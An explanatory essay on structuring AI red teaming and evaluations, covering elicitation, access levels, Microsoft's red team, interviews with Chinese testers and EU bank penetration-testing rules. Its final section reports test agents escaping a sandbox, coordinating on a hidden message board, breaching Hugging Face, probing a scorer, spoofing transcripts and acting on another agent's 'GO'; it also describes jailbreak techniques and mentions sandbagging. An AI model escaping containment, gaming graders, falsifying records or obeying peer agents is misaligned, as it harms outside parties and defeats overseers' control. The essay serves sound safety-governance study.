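# Organising red teams and security tests of AI systems without stopping evaluation

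## What red teams and evaluators need, and how security rules can stop them

Red teaming means testing a system by having people or programs attack it as an adversary would. AI companies took the term from computer security, which had taken it from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with red pieces for the enemy. The paper then follows it through Cold War simulations to the US National Security Agency, which began using teams to attack classified computer systems in the 1980s.

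Security specialists still use the term "red team" fairly strictly. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a red team as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" on an organisation's defences. The authorisation matters because without it the same actions would be a crime in most countries. It normally comes with a scope, a written statement of which systems and actions a test may and may not include. *Red Teaming for Program Managers*, a guide in a US government archive, advises managers to settle the scope along with the budget and timetable.

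An evaluation is a planned measurement of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or does when somebody forces it. Red teaming is one method. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, describes several others: question sets that a computer grades, tasks that a model works through alone with software tools, and studies of whether people do better at a task with the model than without it. Expert red teaming is deeper but narrower than the automated methods, and AISI usually tries each scenario only once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, red-teaming results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions the members get, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model has.

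Elicitation is the work a tester does to bring out a model's full ability, so that nobody mistakes a low score for a lack of ability. METR (2024), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, separates "real" failures from "spurious" ones in its elicitation guidelines. Real failures include reasoning wrongly about a hard technical concept. Spurious failures are those that a little more work would remove, such as a refusal on ethical grounds or a bug that cuts off the end of the model's instructions. They also include problems caused by the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a tested model's actions from reaching other systems. METR advises testers to fix spurious failures and run the task again, or else to count the run as a success.

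METR offered all this as informed guesswork that it had not yet tried in a full evaluation. The EU has nevertheless adopted the principle in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code as requiring developers to minimise under-elicitation and to match the capabilities of likely misusers.

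### Abilities, safeguards and infrastructure

A tester can target the model's abilities, its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to prevent harmful use or behaviour), or the organisation's own infrastructure. The same result means different things depending on the target. Suppose a tester asks a model to write an attack on a known software flaw, and the model declines. The refusal is a good result in a test of safeguards, but in a test of ability it leaves the tester unable to tell whether the model could have written the attack.

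Infrastructure tests check whether an attacker could get into the developer's or the tester's computers, accounts and stored models. They are the oldest kind of red teaming, but Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies neglect them, concentrating on flaws in the model and overlooking the wider system of people, software and procedures around it. The attacker can also be the model. At more than one organisation in 2026, an agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) found a hole in its sandbox, in effect carrying out an unplanned infrastructure test.

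### What a test may need

Ability tests often need a reduced-safeguard configuration, a version of the model with some safeguards switched off. AISI asks for a "helpful only" model, which has not been trained to refuse requests. It also asks to be able to turn off filters and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the tester chooses. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories of the EU code must give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations. These versions are dangerous because they will help anyone who gets hold of them, including a dishonest tester who wants to carry out a cyberattack.

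Agents in a cyber test may need internet access because real attackers have it. AISI gave agents access for this reason, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), and has since tightened its controls. An agent with a live connection can reach people and companies that never agreed to take part.

Time probably matters as much. The EU code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build software around the model or repeat failed runs, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Longer tests take up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model during the test, so the version tested may differ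 from the one the public gets.

Testers may want to look at the model's internals, which could expose trade secrets or, in the worst case, allow theft of the model. They may also want freedom to publish so that outsiders can check their findings, but full transcripts can contain details about pathogens or effective methods for getting past safeguards.

### Black, grey and white boxes

Security testers describe depth of access by the colour of a box, and AI evaluators have kept the habit.

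| Access | What the tester gets | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs only | Can the model, with these tools, break into this practice network? |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next piece of text | When the model gets a dangerous question wrong, how close did it come to the right answer? |
| White-box | The weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), all internal activity and full documentation | Does the model register a user's politics internally, even where its answers give no sign of it? |

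The access levels are less distinct than the table suggests. Charnock and colleagues classify access to the helpful-only model as black-box because the tester still sees only outputs, so black-box testers are not always limited to the public product. They classify fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box, while other writers call it white-box. An agreement that promises only "grey-box access" therefore leaves much of the tester's access undefined.

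*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that the level of access testers have matters a great deal. Its central point is that a tester who can only send prompts can show that a failure exists by finding a prompt that triggers it, but cannot show that the failure is absent without further assumptions, because there are far too many possible prompts to try. The choice of prompts also biases the result, and a tester with only this access cannot tell whether a filter or the model itself stopped a harmful answer.

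White-box access, they argue, also lets testers use gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output, to search for harmful prompts far more efficiently than by trial and error. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on the closed models of the time by running this kind of search on open models, whose internals anyone could inspect, and then used them against the closed ones. Testers with white-box access can also fine-tune a model, which can bring back harmful abilities that safety training had only hidden, sometimes with a handful of examples.

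The question about politics in the table is adapted from their own illustration, in which an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users who reveal their political views. Prompting may or may not turn up examples of pandering. If a classifier reading the model's internal activity cannot distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence that the model will not treat them differently.

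Casper and colleagues do not think the security objection rules out white-box testing. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run the tests through an interface. It can also have auditors work on site, as nuclear inspectors do, or bind them by contract, as companies do with financial auditors.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more modest view, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access carries fewer risks than deeper access, works whatever the model's design, and gives results that are faithful to how the system behaves in use. I don't think the two positions conflict as much as the papers' titles suggest. Black-box access is often enough to show that a dangerous ability is present, and the case for deeper access is strongest when somebody wants to claim that the ability is absent.

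### Two ways for a test to go wrong

A test can cause harm, for instance when an agent attacks a real company instead of a practice target. Restrictions on a test can also make it miss a dangerous ability that the model has. Harm gets much more attention because it affects an identifiable victim at a known time, and someone has to explain it. A missed ability looks like a good result, and people may not discover the error until well after release.

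Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that finding no harm in a test can be weak evidence of safety. For example, a tester may want to know whether a model produces harmful output on one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000. If 520 prompts produce no harm, the odds on the higher rate fall only to 0.77 of what they were, which is (0.999/0.9995)^520. The same result would be strong evidence against a rate of one in 100.

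Kaur then treats the harm rate as depending on the tester's procedure as well as the model. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a given procedure brings out harm if the model is dangerous, and *q*₀ the chance if its risk is acceptable. One run that finds no harm multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). With Kaur's illustrative values of 0.9 and 0.1, the factor is 1/9, as much evidence as roughly 4,400 prompts from a fixed list would give for the rare harm above. Suppose a security rule takes away the tester's best tools and *q*₁ drops to 0.2. The factor becomes 8/9, and the tester needs about nineteen such runs to get the evidence that one gave before. Readers of a "no harm found" result can allow for this only if they know about the rule.

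Suppose a company has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the attacker must retrieve a hidden piece of data. Under its rules, a model that solves half of them or more cannot be released until stronger safeguards are in place. Twenty-five tasks need only what is already in the sandbox, and the other fifteen need a public software tool that the model has to download.

With internet access, the model would solve 15 of the 25 tasks that don't need the tool and 9 of the 15 that do. It would score 24 out of 40, or 60 per cent, and the company would delay the release. But the security team has cut the connection, so the model solves the same 15 tasks and only one of those that normally need the tool, by working without it. It scores 16 out of 40, or 40 per cent, and the company releases the model to the public, including attackers who have internet access and the tool.

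Repeating the restricted test would only make everyone more confident in the 40 per cent score. Reading the transcripts would help, because fourteen of the failures end at the same failed download. If the evaluators follow METR's advice and count those runs as successes, the score is 30 of 40, or 75 per cent. The restricted test therefore supports a range from 40 to 75 per cent, and it cannot justify the release because the threshold falls within that range. The company could copy the tool into the sandbox and repeat the fifteen tasks with the connection still cut.

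### How security stalls evaluation

Security rules can stop an evaluation most directly by denying evaluators access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report for the British defence institute RUSI, describes developers restricting access because of security concerns, which leaves evaluators without the information they need to do their work. Developers also refuse access for other reasons, and they need not give any reason where testing is voluntary. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) relays reports of one such refusal.

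When the release date is fixed, delays before testing starts leave less time for the tests. Vetting people, writing contracts and setting up secure accounts all take staff time, and Charnock and colleagues note that companies may have few people with the experience to do this work. If these steps take 12 of 20 working days, the remaining eight are enough for AISI's lightest tier of testing, which is automated and takes one to two weeks including the report. But its most thorough tier, with full expert red teaming, can take several weeks.

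The test in the invented example lost realism, but isolation does not always have that effect. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous chemical, biological and cyber abilities, runs its cyber tests with tools in a sandbox that has an automatic kill switch and no internet connection. This isolation makes the tests less realistic only if the tasks need something outside the sandbox.

The same team publishes aggregate statistics and redacted transcripts, and shares the raw outputs only with readers it has vetted. This is defensible with material of this kind, but it means most outsiders cannot check how the team scored an answer. Confidentiality agreements can restrict disclosure further and keep a finding from other developers whose models may share the weakness.

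A security measure is over-restrictive when the lost testing or findings outweigh the risk it removes. Strict measures can avoid this. For example, cutting the connection and supplying the tool locally loses little. Both the losses and the risk are hard to measure, because nobody can list the findings a test would have produced, and Hurel and colleagues concede that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical. They still reject "a blanket restriction" in favour of protections that fit the particular test, partly because there is risk even without deep access. Black-box querying on a large enough scale, for example, can help a rival copy a model.

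Casper and colleagues suggest comparing the risk of leaks from auditors with the risk a developer already accepts from its own staff. Employees know a great deal, and competitors regularly try to hire them, so an auditor working under similar rules may be no more likely to leak. Casper and colleagues are less sure that a company could enforce those rules as firmly on visiting auditors as on employees, at least without laws to back it up.

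## Red teams inside companies and the rules for testing banks

An internal red team works for the company whose product it attacks, so it rarely has to bargain for access the way an outside evaluator does. But its managers can narrow a test, end it early or leave the problems it finds unfixed. What the team achieves depends on who sets its scope, whom it reports to, when in development it starts work, who has to fix what it finds, and who can overrule it.

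AI companies' published safety policies mostly leave these points open. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria they adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median total score was 18 per cent. Most policies use phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic documented a comparable post in detail. The scores cover written promises as of 2025, and a company may do more than it promises. Still, a red team whose finding would delay a launch is in a weak position if there is no written rule on who decides.

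### Microsoft's red team

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, building on security red teams it already had. At first the team looked for conventional security flaws and for ways to fool older machine-learning models. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that the team ran more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024, covering over 100 products, from bare models to finished applications.

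Microsoft's red team only finds risks and leaves the fixes to product teams, which have the staff and money to make them. The red team defines categories of harmful content with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, following a company-wide standard, and partner teams run the routine benchmark tests. The testers therefore do not judge their own repairs, and a product team does not decide alone what counts as harm. The weakness is that the red team depends on others to act on its findings. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who all work for Microsoft, do not say whom the team reports to, whether it can delay a launch, or what share of its findings the product teams fixed.

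In one case, an application that used AI to process video relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. The testers found that an attacker could reach the service's internal resources by uploading a specially made video file. The application's developers then updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access. The flaw was outside the AI model, so a team that tested only the model would have missed it.

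The team chooses its targets by starting from the damage an attack could do and working backwards to the routes an attacker might take. It also drops tests that could not find anything. For example, some attacks hide a forbidden request in base64, a way of writing text as a string of letters and digits. Larger models can often read base64, but smaller ones may not, and trying the attack on a model that cannot read it would probably waste time.

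The team had too many products to keep testing everything by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free toolkit that rewrites prompts in different forms, runs attacks over several turns of conversation, and scores the answers. PyRIT can also use a model without safeguards to write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get another model to ignore its safety training. Because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, repeating an attack automatically also helps the team estimate how often it succeeds.

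People still choose which risks matter, devise attacks that combine several weaknesses, and recognise new kinds of harm. Automated scoring works well for simple questions, such as whether an answer contains hate speech. It is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, where the team has had to bring in specialists. When testers pose as users in distress, a person also has to judge whether the chatbot's reply would help or hurt someone in that state.

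Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that simple attacks often worked as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. One model that accepted text and images usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on an image. This is consistent with Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access, because the Microsoft team was mostly looking for failures rather than trying to rule them out.

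Microsoft alternated between attacking and repairing its Phi-3 language models over several rounds. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect repeated rounds to work better than a single one, partly because a repair can create a new weakness. A company can run repeated rounds only if it brings in the red team while there is still time to change the product.

### Red teaming as "the last pass"

Many companies seem to call it in later than that. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. The researchers recruited them through professional and social networks and then through the interviewees' own contacts. They used two interviews to refine their questions, and the other 15 averaged 46 minutes. Of those 15 people, six worked on AI risks inside technology companies, five did research at universities,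 two worked for outside testing firms and two had joined government projects. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year. The researchers coded the transcripts without preset categories and sorted the resulting 266 codes into 31 groups.

Eleven participants said red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it began just before release. Ren and colleagues call this treating red teaming as "the last pass". It makes serious findings unwelcome, because a flaw in the basic design may force the company to rebuild part of the product after it has spent the money and planned the launch.

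One tester recalled that on the fifth day of a test the boss hinted that the team should let the blue team (the defenders) win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team broke into a weather prediction system, found they could pause its sensors, and made up reports of weather disasters. Managers at first liked the reports so much that they considered using them for promotion on social media, but they later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The weakness was in the system's architecture, and the defenders had no way to fix it.

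Regulation did not always help. At one social media company, four people divided up a list of banned keywords, checked that a comment-writing bot did not use them, and discussed only those words. An outside expert testing a government chatbot worked from a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion. Such tests can show whether a model repeats listed terms, but they will miss harmful advice that uses none of them.

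An engineer at an online shopping company said it aimed to be the "second least" compliant in its industry, because violations were common and regulators were unlikely to single it out. The engineer thought being the safest would mean giving customers a worse product. Ren and colleagues call this pattern "organizational mediocracy", in which a company fixes the worst harms and stops there.

Familiarity also narrowed the tests. One researcher said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs where those colleagues have already put defences. An expert on another project said a manager had told the testers to skip attacks already described online, on the assumption that the engineers had fixed them, so nobody checked whether they had.

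The testers often had little standing to object. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies offered no psychological support to people who spent their days looking at violent or pornographic output. One participant said that men uncomfortable with pornography testing had moved to other work or left. According to the same participant, managers had gradually given the job to women, whom they thought less likely to quit.

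Automation had helped these testers less than it helped Microsoft. Eleven of the 15 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them, and several called them inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Microsoft had the resources to build a toolkit around its own work, which may explain much of the difference. But one tester improvised by using ChatGPT to rewrite a single piece of misinformation in many versions, and said that after the whole team adopted the method, their team began to lead the exercises instead of the blue team.

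The sample was small and recruited partly through friends, so it cannot show how common any of this is. China's content rules also shape what its companies test for, and the study includes few managers who could give their side of a dispute. The interviews do show that a company can lose findings without any security restriction. The weather team's managers could tell it to stop, so nobody had to deny it access.

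Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teams throughout development. Majumdar and colleagues would start before development, when a red team could still ask whether the problem needs AI. They also want companies to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it, and check that the fix has not caused a new problem. They say a company need not fix everything, but that red teaming without a process like this is only for show. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, had already warned that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

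Testers who start early and spend months beside the developers are likely to pick up the developers' blind spots. A company probably needs both an in-house team from the start and, near the end, people who have never seen the product.

### An auditor who reports to the board

A red team cannot easily fix its own reporting line. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest that AI developers follow banks and listed companies in using internal auditors, who examine how a company is run and report directly to its board. The chief audit executive, who leads the auditors, proposes what to examine, and the board approves the plan. The managers under examination therefore do not control the scope or decide whether the board hears the results.

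A red team attacks a product to see whether its defences fail. An internal auditor checks whether the company's whole system for managing risk works, including the red team. If a red team finds a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, the auditor would check when the team reported it, who decided whether the release could go ahead, and whether anyone tried the prompt again after the fix, none of which requires attacking the model.

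Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits at three levels:

| Level | What the auditor examines | Cost and disruption | How quickly the result goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, and whether tests and filters work | High cost; can delay a release | Quickly, as new attacks appear |
| System | Access controls, logs, protection of the weights, response to incidents | Medium | More slowly |
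| Governance | Who approves releases, who can override a safety decision, what reaches the board | Low cost; adds paperwork | Slowest |

The cheapest audits, those of governance, examine the model least directly. A company could have excellent rules for approving releases and still base its approvals on a poor test, so an audit of governance alone would give limited reassurance.

Audits are also hard to schedule. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would happen only once for every three or so releases. Quarterly or continuous audits would keep up better but take more of the developers' and safety staff's time. The auditors are supposed to have unrestricted access to information, but each extra person who can see technical secrets adds to the risk of a leak. The same problem arises with outside assessors who work inside developers.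 Gomez and colleagues discuss tiers of access, time limits and secure rooms for the most sensitive material. They see advantages in having an employee lead the audits and bring in outside specialists where the company can safely admit them.

The EU's Code of Practice already requires developers that sign it to make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance that the company manages its most serious risks properly, but lets them decide how to provide it. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies zero for internal audit, so the proposal rests on experience in other industries. The board may be its weak point, because an auditor who reports to directors is independent of the managers only if the directors are. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies run by their founders.

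### How the EU tests a bank

European financial regulation goes further by involving a public official in the test itself. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires the most important financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. Professional attackers try to break into the firm's live systems, using the methods of criminals or hostile states that might target it. These tests also cover the firm's staff and procedures, whereas an ordinary penetration test usually looks for technical flaws in one system.

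The method comes from TIBER-EU, a voluntary scheme that the European Central Bank (ECB) launched in 2018. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is the current manual. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the binding details and covers systemically important banks, payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year, clearing houses, and the largest exchanges and insurers. The authority in charge can exempt a firm if the risk does not justify a test.

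**The control team.** After the authority notifies the firm, the firm appoints a control team lead and then a control team to run the test. The team should be as small as possible, but its members must be senior enough to reach the management board. They choose the attackers, assess what could go wrong and keep the test secret, using a code name for it where they can. At least one member should be in a position to hear if staff detect the attack, so that the team can step in before someone shuts down a payment system, for example.

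The control team also drafts the scope document, which must list every critical or important function of the firm and give reasons for including or excluding each one. The firm's management body and the authority must both approve it, so a bank cannot leave out its most fragile system without explaining why to the authority.

The authority assigns a test manager and at least one alternate. They follow the test through every phase, check the risk controls and can challenge the attackers' plans. They do not run the test, and the firm remains responsible for any damage. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities not to assign anyone who is supervising the firm at the time of the test, partly so that the firm treats the test as a chance to learn.

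The ECB says the test has no pass or fail, but the test manager can refuse to recognise it if the firm breaks the rules or compromises the test's secrecy or quality. For the largest banks, the ECB may end a faulty test and order a new one, according to its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). If the control team lead and the test manager cannot agree on a crucial decision, each can take it to a superior.

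An outside intelligence company studies who might attack the firm and what they could learn about it, including leaked passwords and details that employees have posted online. It then writes a report proposing attack scenarios, which together must cover interruption of service, tampering with data and theft of confidential information. The control team lead picks at least three scenarios, and at most one may be based on an imagined future threat instead of current intelligence.

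The attackers are normally outsiders. Their team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two other members with at least two years each, and their company must carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. Some firms may use their own employees with the authority's approval, but they must hire outsiders for every third test, and the largest banks may not use employees at all. The ECB explains that employees are used to the firm's systems and already know what its defenders can detect, a problem that Ren and colleagues' interviewees would recognise.

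The blue team is the staff and suppliers who normally protect the firm. Nobody tells them about the test, because people who expect an attack are more alert than usual, and the result would make the firm's defences look better than they are. If they notice something, the control team proposes a way to continue the test in secret, which the test manager has to approve.

The attack phase lasts at least twelve weeks, a minimum that the European Commission bases on experience with TIBER-EU. The attackers work towards agreed targets, called flags, and report at least weekly to the control team and the test managers. They may not deliberately interrupt a critical service, touch systems outside the scope or disclose the results without permission. Both the control team lead and the test managers must approve any change to the plan.

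A red team that gets stuck can receive a "leg-up", meaning information or access that lets it carry on. Suppose it spends five weeks trying to trick employees into revealing a password and fails. A real attacker might have kept trying for another year, so the control team can give the red team an ordinary employee's account to test the defences further inside. The final report records this help. The bank then learns that its staff resisted the trick and also what would have happened if they had not.

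The control team lead may suspend the test in exceptional circumstances that threaten data, assets or critical services at the firm, its suppliers, its business partners or in the wider financial sector. If the test cannot otherwise continue, the lead may ask the authority to allow a limited exercise in which the attackers and defenders work together. Time spent on this exercise counts towards the twelve weeks. The control team, the intelligence company, the attackers and the test managers must all agree to end the attack phase.

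**The joint review.** After the test, the control team lead tells the blue team what happened. The attackers write their report, and the defenders go through it step by step, noting which actions they detected and which log entries prove it. The two sides then replay the attack. They also hold a purple-team exercise, where they work together on the weaknesses and on anything the attackers had no chance to try. The 2025 revision of TIBER-EU made purple teaming mandatory, according to *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

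Finally, the firm sends the authority a repair plan. For each finding, the plan has to give the root cause, the proposed repair and when it is expected to be finished, the people or departments responsible, and the risk of doing nothing. If the test met the rules, the authority issues an attestation, which other EU countries can accept in place of their own test.

| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
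| Scope document | Within 6 months of the authority's notice |
| Threat intelligence | Typically about 4 weeks |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks |
| Attackers' report | Within 4 weeks of the end of the attack |
| Defenders' report, replay and purple-team exercise | Within 10 weeks of the end of the attack |
| Summary of findings and repair plan | Within 8 weeks of the authority's confirmation that both reports are complete |

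A firm that ran the shortest permitted attack and used all the time allowed for the other steps would need about 60 weeks, plus the time the authority takes to approve documents.

### What AI developers could copy

The most useful part of the bank rules for AI developers is probably how they divide power over the test. The managers in Ren and colleagues' study could end an attack because they disliked the result, whereas a bank's control team lead can suspend one only because of a listed danger, not because the result is embarrassing. An AI company could imitate this by giving the test manager's role to an internal auditor or a board committee. This would be weaker than the bank arrangement, because a public authority does not depend on the company for its budget and can withhold an attestation the company needs.

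Several smaller rules would be easy to apply to AI testing. If a developer had to justify everything it left out of scope, readers of a "no harm found" result would know what the testers had not tried. Leg-ups serve the same purpose as METR's advice to remove spurious failures and run a task again, and recording them shows which results the attackers achieved without help. Naming a person responsible for each repair would meet Majumdar and colleagues' demand that findings be acted on.

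Keeping a test secret from the defenders makes sense when an AI developer tests its own infrastructure, or wants to know whether the staff who watch for misuse would notice a real attacker. Secrecy helps little in testing what a model can do, because there may be no human defenders to surprise. The model itself may behave differently during such a test, and a small control team and a code name do not prevent that. Stelling and colleagues mention sandbagging, in which an AI system conceals a dangerous ability, as one reason methods from older industries may fall short.

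The timetable for bank tests suits AI companies better than it suits their models. At one major model every 110 days, almost four would come out during a 60-week bank test. The attack phase alone is three times as long as the 20 working days that the EU code treats as appropriate for most model evaluations. But a developer's access controls and monitoring change more slowly than its models, so a full test of them every few years would be feasible, though expensive. The ECB gives cost and staffing as the reasons for the usual three-year gap between tests.

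A bank also risks less in a security test than an AI company does in many evaluations. The bank stays open whatever the attackers find, so it can learn from a bad result. If an AI model crosses a danger threshold, the company may have to delay its release, which gives managers a stronger motive to keep the test weak. Banks still have mixed incentives, because the ECB wants the tests to serve as a supervisory tool as well as a learning experience, and the findings eventually reach the bank's supervisors.

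The controls on attackers are the hardest part of bank testing to transfer. Under DORA, the attackers are experienced professionals with references, insurance and a contract, and they have read the list of forbidden actions. None of this directly restrains an AI agent carrying out the attack, and a weekly report would come much too late to catch a mistake. The European Commission's rules require the attackers' safety procedures to include "scope and date kill switches". For an AI agent, such technical limits would have to provide most of the restraint that contracts and professional judgement provide in a bank test.

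## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had directed the attack, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cyber evaluation of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must attack flawed software and retrieve a hidden answer.

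OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them with reduced safeguards. According to its technical report on the incident, it left out the filters that stop customers from using its models for dangerous cyber work. The agents also ran without the standing instructions OpenAI gives its products, and without the second model that can review risky actions in those products. Agents running on a research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had never planned to release it. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

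### What OpenAI assumed about isolation

The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own research network. Artifactory could reach the internet to download packages, and many agents shared one login for it. They left notes for each other there, which grew into a message board, and they used previously unknown flaws in the store to reach the internet themselves. The sandbox's isolation therefore depended on the store's. If the tools had been copied into the sandbox beforehand, the agents would have had no store to connect to.

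OpenAI had also treated evaluations as less dangerous than some other work. It already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company concentrated these monitors where it saw the most risk, on major training runs and on models its own staff were using. It did not run them on the July evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the monitors in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

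The missing monitors are harder to defend than the missing filters because a monitor, unlike a filter, can watch a run without changing the score. OpenAI also found that its products' standing instructions and software could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym runs. If those instructions don't change scores on the legitimate tasks, testers could keep them in place.

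OpenAI was also used to earlier models, which stopped when they hit the limits of a sandbox, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The agents in the July tests rarely stopped. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and the benchmark's creators had warned that some might be impossible. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to use the board. OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its products do, and this effort to find the limits of their ability made the escape more likely.

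Testers could check that each task has a solution and give agents credit for reporting tasks that seem broken. OpenAI is now training its models with graders that reward such reports. Dropping every unsolved task would be a poor remedy, because those tasks would reveal a jump in ability.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff first saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in.

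| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Artifactory had crashed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known flaws and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
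| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its own data |
| 19 July | An alert flagged odd activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

On 27 June the monitoring worked and the responders traced the activity to the right evaluation, but they had no rule that such a finding must stop the run. OpenAI left that decision to whoever was on call, whereas a bank test has a named person who can suspend it and an outside official who follows every phase.

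The restart on 7 July was the most damaging mistake. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, but the leaders in charge did not yet understand that agents in separate sandboxes had been working together. By 8 July the agents had found a new way onto the internet and rebuilt their message board. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not notice this. It responded only after an alert about the agents' separate attack on OpenAI's own network, which contributed nothing to the attack on Hugging Face.

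### What METR's investigation found

OpenAI let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to the copy of their report on the blog beSpacific (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary on an Italian technology site.

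OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for answers to copy, but the investigators found that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. Some had read the benchmark's published paper and code and learned that the scorer might also check whether an agent had exploited the intended flaw. Much of what the agents did next was an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

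OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not make that check, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' scores. But a scorer without the check can credit an agent with an attack it never carried out. Loose controls harmed an outside company and probably made the evaluation a worse measure of ability.

Transcripts may not be reliable evidence of what happened in such a run. noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. OpenAI acknowledges that agents tried to falsify their records, but says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. An evaluator who relies on transcripts needs a copy that the agent cannot alter.

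The agents also had trouble recognising who could authorise an action. One reasoned that it should not run code on Hugging Face and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead after reasoning, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" Other agents declined to join, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Testers cannot count on such refusals to keep an evaluation within scope.

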